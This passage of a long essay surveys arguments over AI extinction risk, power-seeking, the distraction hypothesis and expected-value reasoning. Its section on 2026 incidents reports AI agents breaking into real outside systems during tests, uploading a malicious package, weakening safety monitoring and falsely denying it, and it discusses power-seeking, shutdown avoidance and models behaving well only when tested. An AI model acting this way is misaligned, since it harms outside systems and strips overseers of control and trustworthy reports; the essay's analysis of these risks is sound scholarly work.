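David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, sees a wider problem in how people move their worry from one hazard to another. He calls it "regression to the inscrutable," and Pierson and Gibert read him his own description of it in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. He thinks effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have placed "increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks."

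According to Thorstad, researchers looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and concluded that none was likely to kill everyone. He would add pandemics to that list, though he accepts that others disagree. He knows of only one mammal species that disease has wiped out, a rat on a single island. That left future AI and biotechnology, and there was little evidence about either. Thorstad accepts that if existential risk is high this century, it must come from sources like these. But he thinks that once the more plausible risks were found unlikely to kill everyone, people should have become less worried about the rest too.

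Gibert compared this with an author who believes every sentence in a book but also believes the book must contain a mistake. If the author knows that one of 50 sentences is false and has verified 49, the last must be false. But if the author has no separate reason to think the book contains a mistake, verifying 49 sentences is a reason to trust the last. Thorstad agreed, and said nobody has separate evidence that the total risk is high.

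Pierson offered separate evidence that the risk is high. Forecasters with good records had put existential risk this century at about 1 in 100, and specialists at about 1 in 20. Thorstad replied that individual answers varied so much that he doubted they tracked anything, and that people who forecast well a year or two ahead may not be able to forecast much further. Outcome arguments such as the chess comparison are also meant to be separate evidence of high risk, so Thorstad's complaint doesn't refute them. It applies to people whose worry about AI is mostly what was left after they dismissed everything else.

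Thorstad had the same difficulty with engineered diseases. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) says he struggled to get effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat was, so he collected experts' general reasons for doubt before examining the arguments for high risk. Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. Thorstad found that Ord discussed laboratory leaks, the Soviet weapons programme and a murderous cult, but didn't explain how he got from these to that figure. In the podcast, Thorstad recalls that some people refused to give him details because publishing them would be dangerous. He asked one prominent effective altruist why they didn't tell the CIA instead, and got no answer.

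### Why worry collects on hazards that are hard to analyse

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, had described much the same pattern in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (2022), and he did not think it irrational. He considers hazards that at first seem as if they might threaten human survival. For the few most plausible ones, he thinks it reasonable to start with about a 10 percent chance that the risk is major. Anyone who does so should expect better evidence to make them less worried nine times out of ten.

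Evidence is much easier to get for some hazards than for others. Climate scientists have models they can check against past temperatures, and they know how people and other species live in different climates. People studying the danger from AI have to rely on loose analogies, ambiguous words such as "intelligence," and current systems that may be very unlike later ones. So worry about climate change tends to fall as people learn more, while worry about AI stays roughly where it started, even if AI is no more dangerous than climate change.

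Suppose six hazards each have an independent 10 percent chance of being major, and researchers can find out whether the first five are major but not the sixth. There is a 59 percent chance that all five prove minor, and in that case the sixth is the greatest worry simply because nobody could examine it.

Garfinkel's second point is that a rational person should still worry about the sixth hazard more than the others, even if they expect to become less worried as they learn more. There is a nine in ten chance that full knowledge would lower their estimate from 10 percent to almost nothing, and a one in ten chance that it would raise it to almost 100 percent. Those possibilities average out to 10 percent, so expecting to become less worried is no reason to lower the estimate now.

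He compares the situation to a choice between two slot machines. Each has a 10 percent chance of always paying and a 90 percent chance of never paying. One has a model number, so you can call the manufacturer, and you will most likely learn that it never pays. If you do, the other machine, which has no markings, is the better choice, although it probably never pays either. Similarly, people may be right to concentrate on AI and still look too worried to later observers who know more.

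Some readers of *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* thought the starting figure was too high, and others thought it was too low. One reader expected about 99 in 100 alarming first impressions to shrink to a 1 percent risk and the remaining one to become a certainty, which gives a starting figure of about 2 percent. Garfinkel answered that he meant only a handful of hazards, such as nuclear war or, in the 1970s, overpopulation, and that he would start below 1 percent for the collapse of honeybees. Another reader thought that building something more powerful than humans might alone justify starting at 50 percent.

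Thorstad and Garfinkel reach different conclusions partly because Garfinkel treats each hazard separately. If the same people formed all six first impressions in the same way, five false alarms are evidence about how reliable their impressions are. Suppose it is equally likely that 20 percent of such alarming hazards are major or that none are. Each hazard still starts with a 10 percent chance of being major. After five prove minor, the chance that 20 percent are major falls from 50 to about 25 percent, so the chance that the sixth hazard is major falls to about 5 percent.

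Thorstad is therefore right that dismissing the familiar hazards can be a reason to worry less about AI. But on these numbers, dismissing them only halves the estimate, while he would put existential risk this century about a hundred times lower than Ord's 1 in 6. Something else must explain most of that gap, and Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that "all of the disagreement is about priors."

Garfinkel noticed the same thing when people worried about AI ask, as they sometimes do, how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. People who ask this are assuming that the risk is high until evidence lowers it, whereas Garfinkel starts with a low estimate and wants evidence before raising it. His argument isn't aimed at people like Yudkowsky and Soares, who think they already have nearly decisive evidence.

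### Seeking power and seeking all of it

A hazard is easier to analyse when we know which assumptions the argument for it depends on. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) tries to find these assumptions for Carlsmith's six premises. Two of the premises are that AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that will, and that some AI systems will seek power. Both usually rest on a claim called instrumental convergence, which is roughly that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it.

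Thorstad separates three claims that writers often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to seek power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they are likely to seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't establish it.

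One of those arguments starts from systems that have learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded an AI agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that small errors need not grow into catastrophic ones. For example, an AI system that valued green tea slightly too much would have the wrong goal but wouldn't endanger anyone.

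Thorstad also told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. Andrew Ng had at least given GPT-4 a pretend means of doing harm, whereas Thorstad only asked a question. A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do in the middle of a long task.

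The other argument is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, agents do best by keeping their options open. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or enter a room where it can choose among three other outcomes. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. Shutting down gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by entering the room.

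Thorstad points out that this result is only about avoiding shutdown, which an agent might do in order to save the whales. He also thinks that counting outcomes is a poor way to predict behaviour. He imagines engineers replacing the single shutdown outcome with a "Dreamland" of 100 connected states, which the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. By the same counting, the best outcome is then in Dreamland about 97 percent of the time. Either engineers have an easy way to make most agents harmless, or a clever agent would see that all those states are much the same. In the second case, the number of outcomes is not a good reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

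Having many bad options also doesn't make a bad choice likely. Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. If someone shuffled how much he values these four actions, he would usually prefer a crime, but his upbringing didn't set his values at random. Developers don't choose an AI system's values at random either, although they can't choose them precisely.

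Thorstad concludes that the case for power-seeking needs stronger assumptions than its supporters have usually stated. They should say what kind of power they mean and what they assume about how the system works, how well it can learn values, and what environments developers train it in. Researchers can vary a system's training and measure how much harm to others it will accept for a given gain in money or access, but they can't run an experiment on "most possible goals."

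### Results that would count against the risk

A beginner who expects to lose to a chess master should also expect to lose pieces along the way. Most accounts of how AI could take over likewise imply that AI agents will at some stage gain access nobody gave them, deceive people or resist correction:

| Claim about AI agents | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
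| They gain unauthorised access | Agents enter systems outside their task, and do so more often as they become more capable | Agents that have the skill and the opportunity stay within their permissions |
| They deceive their users | Agents hide or lie about what they did | Agents report their own violations, and independent records confirm the reports |
| They resist correction | Agents try to prevent shutdown, retraining or monitoring | Agents accept all three even when this means failing at their task |
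| Developers' corrections stop working | Misbehaviour returns in stronger models, perhaps in subtler forms | Misbehaviour keeps falling from one generation to the next, including in situations that developers didn't train for |
| They accept catastrophic harm to gain power | Agents accept more harm when they have more to gain | Agents refuse to go beyond a modest level of harm, however much they could gain |

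The results in the last column are evidence against the risk only if a dangerous system would probably have failed the test. A weak model may stay within its permissions because it can't break out, and a strong one may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. The last column is also mostly about takeover, so good results there would be weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over control willingly.

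Rare misbehaviour is also hard to rule out. If an agent gets through 3,000 independent trials without a violation, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it commits fewer than 1 violation per 1,000 tasks. But an agent near that limit would commit almost 1,000 violations in a million tasks. Barnett and colleagues may be right that misbehaviour is rare, but how reassuring that is depends on how much damage one violation could do.

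### The incidents of 2026

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers all four. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

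OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, according to Fortune. In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On October 20 the company described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reports that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

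These incidents are good evidence for the first claim in the table, that agents gain unauthorised access. The evidence for deception is weaker, because a model can give a false account of its own actions by mistake. Weakening the monitoring looks like resistance to correction, but an agent that misunderstood its instructions might have done the same.

The incidents also count against some of what the sceptics expected. Thorstad argued that language models understand that they shouldn't pursue a goal at all costs, but Claude pursued its tasks recklessly. A model can evidently give good moral answers in conversation and still act badly during a task. Thorstad can reply that breaking into a computer system is far from disempowering humanity, and that he never denied that models would sometimes go wrong. None of these cases contradicts Barnett and colleagues' claim that people rarely catch AI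 plotting to kill everyone. The companies also found the problems while people could still correct them, as Barnett and colleagues predicted.

Yudkowsky and Soares can cite the incidents as further cases of AI doing what nobody intended. But the Claude models were taking part in cybersecurity tests, so their break-ins are better evidence of carelessness in doing a task than of a wish for power. The models also didn't try to hide the break-ins, which is further evidence of carelessness. Suppose a scheming model would try to hide half of its break-ins and a careless one only 5 percent. Four break-ins that the model didn't try to hide would then be about 13 times as likely from the careless model. This probably overstates the case for carelessness, because a company's list can't include break-ins that a model successfully hid.

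The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. None of them shows that an AI system could keep running without people, control the necessary weapons or factories, or reach every survivor. Capable but careless agents would probably cause such incidents whether or not AI will ever kill everyone. Seeing them might be 95 percent likely if the risk is real and 80 percent likely if it isn't. In that case, they should raise a 10 percent estimate that the risk is real to only about 12 percent. They should raise the estimate much more for anyone who thought the risk was low because AI agents would always stay within their permissions.

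A list of cases also can't show how often agents misbehave. Nineteen cases in a million tasks is 1,000 times the rate of nineteen in a billion, and the number of cases could rise just because more people use agents or companies disclose more. Researchers could test whether agents get more or less trustworthy as they get more capable only if companies published the number of tasks and the number of violations for each new model.

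## Whether worry about everyday harms and worry about catastrophe compete

A claim can take up newspaper space, research money and lawmakers' time even if nobody can test it. Critics suspect that attention to AI catastrophe reduces attention to everyday harms, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. Everyday harms are those that AI causes now or may cause soon, such as bias, fraud, misinformation and job loss. People who worry about catastrophe often reply that they worry about both.

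A *Nature* editorial sided with the critics in June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editors' comparison of extinction talk to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors thought the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a European politician who praised the American companies' voluntary rules and, a few months later, pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. AlgorithmWatch thinks company heads probably saw how powerful the story was, and politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. It doesn't think this required a secret plot.

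A company that warns of extinction without saying how it would happen invites more suspicion, because it can sound responsible without changing anything. A warning that criminals are cloning voices, by contrast, gives banks and police something to act on. But a company can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so its motives are poor evidence of how large the danger is.

Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason to study the two together, since decisions about a technology now can limit people's choices later.

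### The distraction argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

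For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the worry about existential risk and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played risks down. Companies also have to respond to embarrassing failures in their current products. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline.

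California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported," though they accept that some distraction is possible. For instance, a regulator worried about present harms might require companies to remove biased and abusive material from their training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so he has a stake in the answer.

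Their examples refute the claim that politicians and companies have abandoned everyday harms. They are weaker evidence against the claim that talk of extinction has drawn some attention away from those harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, but nobody knows whether it would have grown faster without that talk. As an invented example, suppose newspapers ran 100 articles about biased AI one year and 150 two years later. If they would have run 200 had nobody mentioned extinction, the extinction stories displaced 50 articles even though coverage rose by half.

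### Three experiments with headlines

An experiment can supply the missing comparison by showing extinction stories to some people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three such experiments with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

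Hoes and Gilardi split participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were all about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about AI's immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the results.

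Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance of an outcome within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none:

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
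|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
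| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so about three would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck even if the headlines did nothing. The adjusted P values account for the number of tests.

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. In the third experiment, people in every group thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

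The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment, and the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate more statements, didn't reproduce it. The unadjusted P value for the third experiment implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. If reading the headlines did make everyday harms seem less serious, the fall was probably at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

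These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about job loss or bias. But years of such headlines might have a different effect, and people who say in a survey that they care about bias may not give money or votes to anyone who works on it. The experiments also don't show whether concern about everyday harms reduces concern about catastrophe. One group read only about immediate harms, but the main article gives no figure for how this changed their view of existential risk.

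In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Advocates, donors and lawmakers

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, admitted in response to the article that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument." He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't the reason. He distinguished distraction among individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. He didn't think the second had happened either. Since Biden's executive order in 2023, he had often seen campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics benefit from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling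 to work together.

Others still suspect that worry about catastrophe distracts institutions from everyday harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says that the Zurich experiments are evidence against this distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

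Institutions face much stricter limits on attention than individuals do. A newspaper reader can worry more about extinction without worrying less about fraud, but a committee with ten days for hearings has to divide those days between the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe AI safety and AI ethics as competing for scarce funding and public attention. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 papers on safety with those of 1,770 on ethics. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that have already happened, and the safety papers more with dangers from future capabilities. But both sets covered the problems of AI systems that nobody can inspect, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance. This overlap shows that the two fields could share some work, but it doesn't show that they do.

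Whether the two worries compete for money is harder to judge. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Whether this took money from work on everyday harms depends on what the donors would have funded instead. If they would have funded pandemic research, work on biased algorithms lost no money. But work on discrimination does lose a position if a university gives its only post in AI policy to someone who studies extinction instead.

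Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money flowing to opposing camps has polarised the field. She thinks this leads policymakers to either embrace AI safety or push back against it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. If she is right, talk of catastrophe could harm work on civil rights without distracting anyone from it, because politicians who dislike one kind of AI regulation may come to oppose every kind.

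People with different concerns about AI have also cooperated. In 2026 a coalition that included labour unions and a conservative think tank signed a declaration on AI. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, the signatories want people to be able to shut AI systems down, monopolies to be prevented, and children to be protected from manipulation. The Inquirer notes that not all of them share the most extreme fears about AI.

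### Which warnings move people to act

People who want action on catastrophic risk have their own reason to talk about everyday harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings would get people to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

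Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last. The paper's abstract says that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but its results section says that it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

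This is compatible with the results from Zurich because the two teams measured different things. Suppose someone rates her concern about AI and jobs at 9 out of 10 and her concern about extinction at 5. Reading about extinction raises her concern about it to 7 and leaves her concern about jobs at 9. Hoes and Gilardi would find no distraction, but she would still choose the message about jobs. A forced choice also can't show that the losing message has no effect, since she may care about extinction but care about jobs more.

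Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI. The lack of a pathway may also matter, since messages about weapons of mass destruction, which name a means of killing people, did better than messages about existential risk. But worries about global security at the time could also explain the difference.

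A later message test somewhat supports the idea that people want something concrete. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the polling firm held in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script was an argument that people should fear catastrophe because the heads of AI companies did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script described an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Catastrophe then seemed much more plausible to the participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident.

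The groups were small, and Engagious had changed other parts of the script too, so the incident may not be the only reason people were persuaded. It also seems to have persuaded them more than it should have, since such incidents are only weak evidence about extinction. People who say they want a pathway may be satisfied with one vivid step.

Public opinion may also have shifted since these tests, so a theme that did badly in October 2025 might do better now. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that an online panic followed a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September 2026, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction.

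Andrew Ng thinks such message testing is a reason for distrust. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find what will turn people against AI, then switch to warnings about jobs, children or the environment because warnings about extinction didn't work. His complaint almost reverses the distraction hypothesis, since he suspects campaigners of using everyday harms to advance an agenda that began with catastrophe.

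Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they hope pressure over everyday harms will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They warn that the effort could stop at minor measures such as parental controls on chatbots. Ng is right that a campaigner who hides the real reason for a policy misleads people. But parents who worry about chatbots still deserve an answer to that worry, whatever the campaigner thinks about extinction.

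### Disputes over causes in other AI debates

Critics often contrast speculation about catastrophe with the solid facts about everyday harms. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some evidence about how different the arguments are. They analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, said about AI's risks to human existence, jobs and personal relationships. A September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

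Truong and colleagues used language models to break each guest's argument into premises. A premise could be about a present fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value. DeepSeek and Claude each did every task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. The models then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for conflicts between them. The researchers called a conflict a "root" if settling the others wouldn't resolve it.

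Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks catastrophic risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many good AI systems could help us recover from failures. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate some jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without help.

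Premises about causes are common in any argument, so a simple count would not show whether they are unusually contentious. Truong and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises, which the table gives in brackets:

| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Present facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human existence | 40.1% (28.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 19.0% (38.6%) |
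| Jobs | 37.8% (29.0%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 7.5% (33.8%) |
| Relationships | 42.3% (24.0%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |

In all three debates, premises about causes account for more of the disagreement than their share of all premises would predict, and premises about present facts account for much less. The result for causes is least certain in the jobs debate, where the 95 percent confidence interval for the excess runs from 0.4 to 17.3 percentage points. People in the relationships debate also seem to disagree partly about what counts as a genuine relationship, though there were too few arguments to be sure.

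There is some reason to doubt the pattern. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work by Koçak in which language models diagnosed the sources of conflicts nearly as well as people did, but attributed too many conflicts to disagreements about causes. If the newer models share this tendency, it could have inflated the figures for causes in every debate. Podcast guests are also unlikely to represent everyone who argues about AI.

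It can also be unclear how a harm short of catastrophe would come about. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction because experts disagree about the mechanism should be equally wary of confident forecasts of mass unemployment. But economists can check those forecasts against earlier waves of automation and current employment figures, and nobody has comparable data on extinction. When a harm has already happened, such as a fraud committed with a cloned voice, investigators can often trace how it happened.

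### What it proves to worry about both

A person can consistently worry about both biased hiring software and human extinction, and many people probably worry about both kinds of harm. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 percent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, and that 57 percent in their own five-country survey are concerned about its effect on jobs. If both figures held for the same population, at least 17 percent would share both concerns, and the real overlap is likely much larger. The two concerns can even be about the same events, if everyday harms accumulate until society collapses.

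Some measures would also help prevent both everyday harms and catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues list safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A government could require any of these after a chatbot encourages suicide, and the inspectors it hires could later check models for more dangerous abilities. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people supported all six policies it proposed whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

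With other measures, a government that cares about both problems may still have to choose between them. Restricting models that developers give away might keep a dangerous one from a terrorist, but it would also leave more power with a few companies, which many people who worry about everyday harms want to prevent. Ng complains that large companies call AI dangerous to block competitors who give their models away.

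None of this makes a catastrophe more probable. Price's reply answers the complaint that worrying about catastrophe takes too much attention from everyday harms, but it doesn't explain how AI could kill everyone. The same reply would defend worrying about hostile aliens, since people can worry about aliens and biased software at the same time.

Evidence about everyday harms can also be evidence about the risk of catastrophe when the two have a common cause. If developers spent years trying and failing to stop their chatbots from flattering users, that would be some evidence that they would also struggle to control more capable systems. That would be true regardless of how many people worried about flattery, extinction or both.

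## How much must be known about a risk before acting on it

People often take precautions against dangers they can't fully describe. This weakens the practical objection that nobody knows what to do about an AI catastrophe without knowing how it would happen. Whether a precaution against AI is worth taking depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much the precaution would reduce that likelihood, and what its downsides would be.

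### Small chances of enormous losses

Economists and philosophers often compare options by their expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose 10,000 people live below an old dam that has a 1 percent chance of bursting this winter and killing them all. The expected loss is 100 lives. Lowering the reservoir would halve the chance, saving 50 lives on average, but the town would lose some of its electricity and two people would die of cold. Lowering the reservoir is much better, although the dam will probably hold either way.

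The costs and benefits of lowering the water balance when the dam has a 0.04 percent chance of bursting. The town doesn't need to know how the dam would burst, as long as it has good reason to think that the chance is higher than that and that lowering the water would halve it. But the second claim is hard to defend without knowing how the dam might burst. Lowering the water may halve the chance if the dam is cracked, but not if the danger comes from a saboteur with explosives.

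In a paper on the value of preventing existential catastrophe, David Thorstad pointed out that if humanity faces a high risk every century, surviving this one achieves little, because another disaster will soon follow. Survival is worth far more under the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, criticising the paper, argues that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high.

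Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent this century. If it stays at 10 percent per century, removing this century's risk adds one century to humanity's expected future. If it instead falls to one in a million per century, as it might under the "time of perils" hypothesis, removing this century's risk adds about 100,000 centuries. Someone who gives that hypothesis only a 1 percent chance should therefore still expect to add about 1,000 centuries. On these numbers, the hypothesis accounts for nearly all of the expected gain even if it is probably false, as Thorstad's paper concluded.

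Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit": giving an implausible claim a probability that is small but large enough to matter, without offering much new evidence for it. He objects that anyone could do the same for countless other claims. Pascal's wager recommends believing in God because there is some chance of an infinite reward, but there might also be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad invents a "time of carols," in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would readily give it a probability below 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. In his view, the right response is to argue that the claim is implausible, rather than to balance it with an equally unlikely happy future.

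Thorstad also gives a mathematical reason to expect most of these probabilities to be tiny. The probabilities of futures that rule each other out can't add up to more than 100 percent, so at most 100 of them can have a 1 percent chance each. The time of perils also requires several things to be true: the risk must be high now, fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth of its present level or less, and then stay low for perhaps a million years.

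Chappell replied in the comments that he had used the 1 percent only to illustrate how expected value works, and that he expected it to satisfy only people whose own estimates were reasonably close to it. He thought Thorstad's paper had dismissed the hypothesis for being probably false, when dismissing it would require its probability to be vanishingly small. He also found the time of carols much less credible than the time of perils.

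Chappell's arithmetic is right, but the probability needs an argument, as Thorstad says. If the time of perils hypothesis has a one in a billion chance of being true, instead of 1 percent, it adds less than four days to humanity's expected future. The expected value formula can't show which probability is better.

Some philosophers would ignore sufficiently small probabilities, so that remote chances of enormous outcomes don't determine every decision. The cutoffs that Thorstad lists range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 quadrillion. A 1 percent risk of extinction is far above all of them, but the chance that one person's action prevents extinction may fall below some. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggested that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. A $1,000 donation would then have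 about a 1 in 100 billion chance, which is below some of the cutoffs.

Two weeks after Thorstad's reply, Chappell (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*. He argues that superintelligent AI is only a matter of time, that it has at least a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which ones. If humanity had a 90 percent chance of surviving superintelligent AI, a 1 percent chance of its arrival would mean a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, which is still an expected loss of about eight million of the people now alive.

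One reader answered that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade should start at well below 1 percent, because it could arrive in so many decades. Chappell replied that a decade isn't typical if progress is extraordinary and experts take the possibility seriously. The reader then recalled that in 1843 Ada Lovelace had warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. Progress had seemed fast then too, but nobody completed a general-purpose electronic computer until 1945.

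The reader also thought that current language models were not a step toward superintelligence. That view has become much harder to maintain since the exchange in January 2026. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This progress is a reason to take superintelligence more seriously than the time of carols, which nobody is trying to bring about. But it is much weaker evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone than that somebody will build it.

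### Whether governments should use these probabilities

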